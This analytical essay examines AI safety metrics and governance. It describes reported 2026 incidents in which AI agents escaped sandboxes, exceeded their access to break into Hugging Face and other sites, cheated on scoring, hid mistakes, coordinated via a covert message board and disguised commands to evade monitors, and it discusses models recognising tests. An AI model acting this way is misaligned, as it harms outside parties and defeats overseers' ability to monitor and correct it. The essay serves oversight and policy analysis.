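AISI tested what the models can do with safeguards off, so its results don't measure how often the safeguards would stop an attacker. OpenAI reports that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, a factor of almost five.

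GPT-6 Astra has a much better pass rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it poses a greater risk of at least one harm, the takeover of a network like Zero Energy without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this even when it cooperated fully, so its poor refusal rate added no such risk. Each time GPT-6 Astra fails to refuse, it might help an attacker do this, so the risk has risen from roughly zero even though the refusal rate has improved. For simpler attacks that both models can carry out, the improvement in refusals may well outweigh the increase in skill.

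The 8.5 percent is not the chance that an attack will succeed. An attack that takes many hours gives safeguards many opportunities to interrupt it, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting an answer, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one.

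### Fewer departures from the sandbox

A model can also become more capable and misbehave less. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which testers run a model, and recorded how often a model used files or login details from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

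Mythos 5.2 had fewer sandbox escapes than its predecessor, but not simply because it was less capable. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was also better at finding security flaws. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can check. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so METR was in effect comparing Mythos 5.2 with its predecessor.

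A forecast of Mythos 5.2's failure rate based on Mythos 5's record would have been more than twelve times too high, which is a good counterexample to the idea that failure rates must rise with capability. AISI measured what models could do when told to attack, while Anthropic measured what they did when nobody had asked them to leave the sandbox. Training can greatly change how models behave without such instructions, without reducing their ability.

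Growth in use could still offset the improvement. If use grew at the pace in Trout and colleagues' index, about 350 percent a year, and the average damage per failure stayed the same, the growth would cancel a twelvefold fall in the failure rate after about 20 months. That is a long time in AI development, so Anthropic would have a chance to reduce the rate again.

### A model that suspects a test

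The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is harder to interpret if the model detected that it was in a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can make its behavior there a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 more often flagged that it might be in a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

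Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model recognizes the test. Then

measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

In the worst case, the model leaves the sandbox only in scenarios it doesn't recognize as tests. If it recognizes a fraction a of the scenarios, its departure rate in the rest is then 3.1 percent divided by (1 − a).

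| Share of scenarios in which the model recognizes the test | Highest possible rate when unaware |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.2 percent |
| 80 percent | 16 percent |
| 92 percent | 39 percent |
| 96 percent | 78 percent |

If Mythos 5.2 recognized the test in 92 percent of scenarios and always behaved well when it did, its behavior when unaware could be no better than the measured behavior of Mythos 5. That level of awareness is plausible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. But that figure comes from a different test, so it can't be used directly in the formula for Anthropic's test.

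The worst case also relies on uncertain assumptions about test awareness. A model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it may not act differently even if it does reach that conclusion. Mythos 5 may also have recognized some of its tests, in which case its rate when unaware could have been above 39 percent. Awareness could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in a test has real consequences.

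The result for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, is some evidence against awareness of being tested as the main explanation. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but left the sandbox at almost the same rate, in 3.3 percent of scenarios. If suspicion were the main reason for the low rate, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. The models may differ in other ways that hide the effect, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Still, it seems more likely than not that much of the improvement is real. There is less reason to be confident in 3.1 percent as an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would do the same in ordinary work.

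Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for the Zero Energy results. A model can't break into a network without the necessary skill, so the two newer models' successes show real ability even if they detected the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model might fail for lack of skill, time or effort.

Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in use, where a clean result would be stronger evidence. That comparison depends on being able to see what models do, and AISI finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

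## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the record before them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later called it the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorization. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of varying seriousness. Some had happened months before the breach, when the public record still looked clean.

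### The argument from one safe release to the next

Before July, developers had some reason to cite their safety records, because they had released a series of increasingly capable models without a disaster. Anthropic gave its own record some weight even in its cautious risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

Scott Alexander criticized a blunter version of this argument in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In this version, safety researchers must be oversensitive because they worried about models trained with 10^23 and then 10^24 calculations, which turned out to be safe, and now they worry about models trained with 10^25.

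Alexander objects that this reasoning fails when something is bound to happen eventually. People who expected Fidel Castro to die years before he did were still right that he was mortal. A doctor who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug may see no harm until the dose is too high.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that one of a developer's next 20 models will be the first dangerous one, with each equally likely, and a 5 percent chance that none will be. Each model then starts with a 4.75 percent chance. After n safe releases,

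chance that the next model is dangerous = 0.0475 ÷ (1 − 0.0475 × n)

| Safe releases so far | Chance that the next model is dangerous | Chance that any remaining model is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| 5 | 6 percent | 93 percent |
| 10 | 9 percent | 90 percent |
| 15 | 17 percent | 83 percent |
| 19 | 49 percent | 49 percent |

Each safe release should make this observer a little less worried about the whole series but more worried about the next model.

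Littlewood and Strigini's rule for software projects gives the opposite result, because each success lowers the chance that the next project fails. The rule treats every project as another try at the same thing, while in the table each model is a step closer to a possible threshold. The record of earlier models is good evidence about a new model if the risk stays much the same from one model to the next, but weak evidence if the risk grows with capability.

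One of Alexander's readers asked when the doctor should conclude that the drug is harmless. Alexander answered that the evidence does build up, so if Castro were still alive at 150, that would call for another explanation. But actuaries have tables of how long people live, and nobody has a comparable table for AI. An observer who started with a 50 percent chance of any danger, instead of 95 percent, would put it at only 33 percent after ten safe releases, and there is no agreed way to choose between those starting points.

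Another reader pointed out that many deaths come with some warning. Someone who has just had a clean cancer scan is less likely to die next month than the average person of the same age. If dangerous behavior in AI also develops gradually, and developers check for it, a clean result is stronger evidence of safety than Alexander's examples suggest. There were early warning signs at OpenAI in 2026, but the company did not act on them in time.

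### Two months of warnings

The breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with many of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could install software from a package store on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe the sequence of events.

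| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 8 | An agent in training, stuck on a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach, tried to get onto the internet and failed |
| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving notes for each other in the package store, which became a message board |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time |
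| June 26 | Agents gained administrator control of the store |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 4–7 | The store crashed, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the known flaws, and testing resumed |
| July 8 | Agents got out again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

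Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that a language model helped pick the attack out of routine security alerts. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyze the attacker's logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. A typical red-team test would have counted those refusals as passes, but they led the staff to use an open-weight model instead.

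On July 17, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

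METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope.

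They also found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had tampered with the record by disguising one command as another in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. If agents get better at tampering, developers will have less reason to trust a low incident count.

OpenAI's data contained warning signs well before the breach. An agent had used someone's exposed Hugging Face login token as early as May 13, and the internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security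 team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

On July 10, a count of serious breaches would probably still have been zero, but a count of near misses would have been rising for two months. The June 27 alert gave OpenAI's staff a chance to act early, as Goldman Sachs did in December 2006.

### What turned up when people looked

After the breach, OpenAI put a two-week pause on its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Other developers began to check their own records. The Chinese business daily 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs and disclosed three escapes, all in tests with outside partners whose sandboxes had network faults. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The newsletter writer Parekh, in *AI*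 (2026), reports that a Meta model also got out of a badly configured sandbox and into another company's systems.

Outsiders found some of OpenAI's cases first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report that independent researchers published on September 4 about a German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On September 5, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

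On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. These included models hiding mistakes, searching for exposed credentials, and uploading data to public websites without asking the user (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month the company acknowledged dozens of other cases, including a breach of an Australian government website and its agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

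On September 20, an agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI responded by again pausing training of its most advanced models. The escape was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since it announced stronger controls on August 18.

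On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation. They ranged from attempts to get around a monitor to website hijacking, and they occurred in both internal tests and real use. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

In September, the public was mostly learning about events from earlier in the year, which made the month look unusually bad in the news. Until the escape on September 20, according to Kahn, OpenAI had not reported any activity after July 20.

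| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads to public file-hosting sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | September 16, 2026 |
| More than 16,000 requests to a UN data site, getting around a filter | April to June 2026 | September 26 |
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 (OpenAI's role on July 21) |
| Escape to a public chatbot | September 20 | September 25 |

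An incident rate for June calculated in July would therefore have been much lower than one calculated in October.

### More capable models, more runs or better searching

The number of runs, the share that go wrong and the share of failures that somebody finds probably all rose in 2026.

The best explanation for the sudden jump in known cases is better searching. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools. After the breach, it searched millions of past runs with monitors it had improved to recognize what the agents had done.

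AiNews reports that before the summer, an OpenAI system built on an earlier model, GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents. It caught every incident employees had reported, plus others that would have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's review shows how easy it is to miss rare events. It found three escapes in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about an 80 percent chance of containing none.

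The number of runs matters because small rates can produce large counts. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of adversarial tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape the sandbox 1.5 percent of the time when the task could not be solved inside it. At that rate, a million runs would include 15,000 attempts. The 1.5 percent rate is about 700 times the rate in Anthropic's review of past tests, mostly because the adversarial tests were designed to provoke escape attempts, while the review counted cases in which an agent reached another company's computers. A total that mixes the two is hard to interpret, and there are no public figures for monthly runs that would allow it to be converted into a rate.

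Better searching and more runs cannot explain everything, because there is also evidence that the models changed. OpenAI applied the same kind of review to different stages of a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI measured rates and looked back over the whole run, so neither more runs nor a change in monitoring should account for these increases.

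The increase came partly from training, not from greater ability alone. Some training tasks rewarded agents for cheating, which taught them to cheat more. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. Developers can reduce this tendency by changing what they reward, as the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggests.

Greater ability made the breach possible. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and considered it secure, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. Even years of use by weaker models without a breach would have been poor evidence that the sandbox could hold stronger ones. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected and that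 it also had things to improve internally. Growing capability and weak controls can both be part of the explanation, because a weak control may do no harm until a model can exploit it.

### Was the breach a one-off?

Some people at OpenAI told Mills they saw the Hugging Face breach as a one-off. The conditions were unusual. The agents had fewer safeguards than customers' versions, and some could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

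Impossible tasks were also a major factor. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce agents' likelihood of attacking outside systems during the same test by a factor of more than 100.

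The breach may also have been unusually severe. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a July 28 update that it had found nothing else as serious, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the breach the most severe incident. Mills reports that most of the known episodes had caused no known harm in the outside world, and that the total includes failed attempts.

But the behavior also occurred outside that one strange test. The agents that started the first message board in May were doing ordinary training tasks, such as finding a missing data file. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, played a smaller part in the breach, although in a version with reduced safeguards. The September escape happened during an information search, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The evidence therefore supports the view that the extent of the breach was a one-off, but counts against that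 view for the kind of behavior involved.

If breaches this severe turn out to be rare, a trailing measure that includes July 2026 will overstate the risk for a while, as VaR often did after a turbulent year. Monitoring has improved. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI found out, but OpenAI's monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. According to Parekh, staff still took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

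Better detection will also make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones. Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days. It favors disclosure even when it is unsure whether a case matters. Next year's total could therefore exceed this year's even if the models behave better.

### Below California's reporting threshold

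Better disclosure matters because the law did not require every incident to be reported. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

The likely reason is that the threshold focuses on extreme harm. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach exposed credentials and some private data, but nobody was hurt.

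Another part of the law covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It might apply here because some agents disguised their commands, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

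A regulator who assessed the summer's incidents by mandatory reports under California's law could therefore have missed what OpenAI itself called a "warning shot", although OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. GovAI wants reporting rules to include near misses. Such rules would have covered some of the events of May and June.

A high reporting threshold keeps a small agency from receiving tens of thousands of reports about failed attempts in tests, which would be hard to handle and might hide the serious ones. But it also means that a lack of official reports is evidence only about the worst outcomes.

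### Did a clean record make developers less careful?

VaR readings fell in quiet years, and banks then borrowed more. The evidence for similar feedback in AI is thin.

OpenAI's test environment is one possible example of this feedback. Many agents shared one set of login details for the package store, and the company concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". A history without escapes may have led the company to underestimate that threat. But a company that had never thought of this danger might have built the same system, so that explanation fits the example at least as well as feedback from a safe record.

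The decisions of early summer are more suggestive of complacency. Staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, and they restarted security tests on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken control of the package store. By then agents had broken the rules several times without causing a disaster, and staff may have grown used to it. But poor communication would explain both decisions equally well, since the leaders in charge did not know about the message board.

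Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, made a similar point about people who follow AI: "We have become numb to all this." Mowshowitz thinks they now expect misbehavior from models and respond only when it interferes with a planned use. But in the same post, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards, which is the opposite of what one would expect from people who had become numb.

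In February 2026, during the quiet period, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped an important promise to hold back training if it could not ensure adequate safeguards in advance. It mainly cited competition, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals went ahead. A clean record may have made the change easier to defend, but competition is enough to explain it. Similarly, in the debate over bank leverage, pressure from creditors could have produced much the same behavior as VaR limits.

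Users may be a likelier source of feedback than developers. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have warned that financial institutions could come to trust AI because it does well on simple tasks, then rely on it for harder ones where that trust is not justified. Experienced Claude Code users do approve fewer actions individually, but they also interrupt the agent more often. To test the warning, researchers would need to know whether people give an agent more access after a long run without trouble, and whether it then fails more often. The 2026 incidents cannot settle this, because most of them began in developers' own training and tests.

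Some decisions clearly contradicted the feedback claim. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, before any of the summer's breaches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do, and at the highest capability level it requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. On August 7 OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in hacking, and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. A clean record would not have changed that requirement, but the requirement depends on the company recognizing the ability in time.

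After the breach, developers tightened their controls. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the first pause, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work. These steps were sensible, but much of the tightening came after the harm, as it did at the banks. What happens after the next quiet period will be a better test of feedback. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so the company will have a reason to cut back on monitoring after a year without a serious alert.

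## Proposals for AI safeguards that tighten as capability rises

Several proposals would tighten safeguards as AI systems become more capable, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) follows the bank rules most closely. Macro-prudential rules, such as the countercyclical buffer, address risks that build up across a whole financial system.

Mehta's plan covers the models that AI companies use internally. These are often the most capable versions, staff use them before customers do, and few rules apply to them. The plan includes a warning system in which company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of experts with a response plan ready. It would also watch for problems that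 appear at several companies, such as a trick that bypasses the safeguards on two companies' models, since a single company could easily miss the pattern.

The rest of the plan consists of safety buffers. These are more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on what a model may do, rather than the spare capital a bank holds as its buffer. Three measures determine how large the safety buffer must be.

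### Compute, autonomy and reach

Effective compute-at-risk is a rough estimate of how much a model could affect if it stopped acting as intended:

effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Effective training compute is the amount of computation used to train the model, usually adjusted for improvements in training methods. Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1. A model gets 1 for autonomy if it is as free to act as any system in the industry, and 0 if it cannot act at all. Reach compares the systems and users the model could affect with those the most widely deployed model could affect.

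The name resembles value-at-risk, but the result is neither a loss nor a probability. Mehta compares it to risk-weighted assets, which are also rough estimates that regulators find useful. Of the components of expected harm, the measure covers exposure and, loosely, severity, but not how often the model fails.

The other two measures partly fill that gap. One is a count of red-teaming hours:

weighted hours = sum over all testing teams of (hours × independence × access)

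Access gets a placeholder weight of 1.0 if the team can examine the model's internals, 0.7 if it can retrain the model, and 0.2 if it can only send queries like an ordinary customer. The formula counts hours and ignores what the testers found, so Mehta treats a low total as a sign of uncertainty rather than danger. The remaining measure, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and rates how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

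### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to an invented research agent, Model X, which about 400 people use inside a large AI company. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective training compute | 3 × 10^26 | – | The company disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Many tools, lasting memory and long tasks, but no right to deploy code by itself |
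| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Internal use only, but its code can end up in other systems |

The best estimates give 3.15 × 10^25. The rule uses the upper end of each range, however, so that companies pay for withholding information:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it. In that tier, a model needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of red-teaming.

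| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because its behavior gets worse on long tasks. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing code into the shared system, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

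The weights give the company a good reason to give outsiders access. The company is 412 weighted hours short. Its own team would need 1,373 more hours to cover the shortfall, while the national institute would need only 412 if it had full access.

Full disclosure of the company's tools would not have moved Model X out of the strictest tier, so the penalty for secrecy works less well here than Mehta suggests. Mehta says that Model X is in that tier because the company disclosed its tools only partially, which widened the range for autonomy. But even if autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70, the uncertainty about reach would still put the upper estimate at 5.25 × 10^25, above the line.

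A more serious problem is that a multiplied score is low whenever one factor is low. A very capable model in a secure sandbox has almost no reach, so it would need almost no buffer under this score. Mehta anticipates this and sets a small minimum reach for models above a certain capability. That minimum would have to be fairly large to matter, because with Model X's compute and an autonomy of 1, the strictest tier begins at a reach of 0.17, higher than the best estimate for an agent with 400 users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in sandboxes that OpenAI considered secure, so an assessor would probably have given them a reach close to zero.

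### When the whole frontier moves

Mehta adds a countercyclical part, which requires more of every large AI company when capability is growing quickly. The Capability Surge Index would guide this part, as the credit-to-GDP gap guides the bank buffer. Its main input is the recent growth rate of effective compute-at-risk, added up across the largest companies. As with the bank buffer, the coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten.

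Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the frontier, so the total understates growth shared by all companies, which is the kind of build-up the plan is meant to detect. Suppose that in one year every company uses 50 percent more compute, and every model becomes twice as autonomous and reaches twice as many people. On a fixed scale, the total would be six times as large. But each model's position relative to the frontier is unchanged, so the scores for autonomy and reach stay the same and the total rises by only 50 percent.

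Relative scoring can lower the requirements for a model that hasn't changed. If the most autonomous system in the industry becomes twice as autonomous, Model X's upper score for autonomy falls from 0.85 to about 0.43. Its compute-at-risk drops to 3.2 × 10^25, which moves the model out of the strictest tier.

Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it follows the industry. It can help a regulator with limited staff compare companies at one moment and decide which models to examine first, but it is the wrong choice for measuring growth. The index's two other inputs, progress on standard tests of AI agents and the crossing of danger levels announced in advance, could still register a rise in the whole frontier. The simplest fix would be to compare every model with the frontier of a fixed date, as price indices use a base year, and let scores exceed 1.

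### Lag and calm periods

Mehta ties the ordinary buffers to trailing measures because companies find it harder to time releases around them than around a fixed threshold. The lookback window would be weeks to a few quarters long. If risk doubled every four months, a three-month average would understate its present level by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2.4 for a twelve-month average. Mehta adds forward-looking triggers, which tighten controls at once if a model crosses a danger level in a test. This combination deals well with the lag in trailing measures, but it helps with a new kind of danger only if somebody has thought to test for it.

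Requirements would relax when progress slows. Suppose a good measure of the industry's capability rises from 100 to 800 in a year and then stays at 800. Its growth rate falls to zero, so the countercyclical part of the buffer disappears while capability is at its highest level. The ordinary buffers would remain, which limits the loss of protection.

The comparison with credit is weak here. Much of the danger from a lending boom passes once borrowers repay their debts or default, but a model keeps its abilities, and people may go on finding harmful uses for them long after progress slows. Bank regulators also release the capital buffer in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. There is no similar reason to loosen AI safeguards during a crisis, or just because a year had few incidents.

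Mehta's best argument for relaxing safeguards is that a system which visibly loosens when progress slows is more likely to survive a change of government than one that only gets stricter. Bank regulation supports this concern, since the United States has already cut its extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. But a regulator could get the same benefit by relaxing requirements when defenses have improved, and better defenses would at least be evidence that the risk had fallen.

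### Where the comparison with banks fails

Mehta lists four differences between AI and banking.

An accountant can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its equity, but capability has no equivalent check. This makes gaming easier, which Mehta considers the plan's most important structural weakness. The proposed defenses resemble those in the Basel rules: standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's own score and the standard one, and outside audits.

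No market continuously prices the risk that an AI company poses. Anthropic now has a share price, but it mostly reflects expected profits, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. The lack of a market measure may matter less than it seems, because market measures of bank risk were also low in 2006, just before the financial crisis.

AI capability cycles are also shorter, at weeks to quarters by Mehta's estimate, while credit cycles last years. The Basel buffer gives banks up to 12 months to comply with an increase, which would be too long for AI safeguards.

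Finally, AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Central banks can supply cash when bank buffers fail, as they did in March 2020, but nobody can do anything comparable once a misaligned system has spread. This difference matters most because AI safeguards would need to be stricter than bank buffers to give the same protection.

Mehta raises the objection that the plan resembles bank regulation but lacks the conditions that make it work, and so offers false assurance. Mehta replies that the plan borrows the function of the bank rules, not their form, and that the measures are a starting point for pilot exercises to calibrate and, if necessary, refute. That is a fair defense of a pilot, but the exercises would mainly record how fast people sort reports, apply fixes and end a breach. They would test the warning system but reveal little about whether models with a high compute-at-risk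 actually cause more harm. Until somebody checks that, a regulator should be reluctant to loosen any safeguard because of a low score.

The pilot Mehta proposes is also voluntary, because the US agencies that would run it cannot require companies to report. A coordinator with the power to require reports could abuse it, for instance by using the reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favor. Mehta therefore wants any law granting that power to limit how officials use the data and to expire unless legislators renew it.

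Other proposals are less closely modeled on banking.

| Approach | What it relies on | Looks back or ahead | Cost of getting it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mehta's buffers | Compute, autonomy, reach and testing | Back over recent growth, with some forward-looking triggers | A low score for a dangerous model, or needless audits of a safe one |
| Capability thresholds | Tests of what a model can do | Ahead, for abilities that someone tests | Safeguards that arrive late, or a delayed release |
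| Waiting periods | The arrival of a much stronger model | Neither | Slower research, possibly for too little protection |
| Wider incident reporting | Near misses and internal failures | Back | Missed warnings, or staff time lost on trivial reports |
| Scenario models | Estimated chances and sizes of harm | Ahead | Precise figures that rest on bad guesses |

### Thresholds and safety margins

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds include one for AI that improves AI, which is met when a full model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Whether a new model meets a threshold depends on its own abilities, so a lack of incidents with earlier models doesn't affect the result.

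*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. A company should set its threshold below the dangerous level, and some arithmetic shows how far below. Suppose it tests its models every T months, needs L months to prepare safeguards, and expects capability to double every d months. Then

threshold ÷ dangerous level = 2^(−(T + L)/d)

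If testing and preparation take three months each, the threshold should be at about 59 percent of the dangerous level if capability doubles every eight months, and at 41 percent if it doubles every 4.7 months. These doubling times are AISI's earlier and later estimates for security tasks. A company that relied on the earlier estimate would have expected six months between reaching the threshold and reaching the dangerous level, but would have had about three and a half. The margin therefore still depends on a trailing measure, the past rate of progress, and a sudden jump in capability could use it up at once.

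Company policies are rarely precise enough for such a calculation. The review scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with results from 8 to 34 percent. Most policies used terms like "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in what a would-be attacker can do) without defining them, and none set a clear numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The review covers only written policies, so some companies may do better in practice. Anthropic has also replaced the May 2025 policy that the review scored.

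Some policies could also become weaker even if the danger stayed the same. In the version reviewed, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning may be correct for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Companies can also remove thresholds. xAI's draft policy contained specific ones, and its model Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking in July 2025. The final policy, published in August, left them out.

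These policies now carry some legal weight. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a policy that meets set criteria. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modeling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code does not define the term and that experts don't agree on what it means.

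OpenAI's own legislative proposal has the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specifies thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would carry out assessments.

### A waiting period for new models

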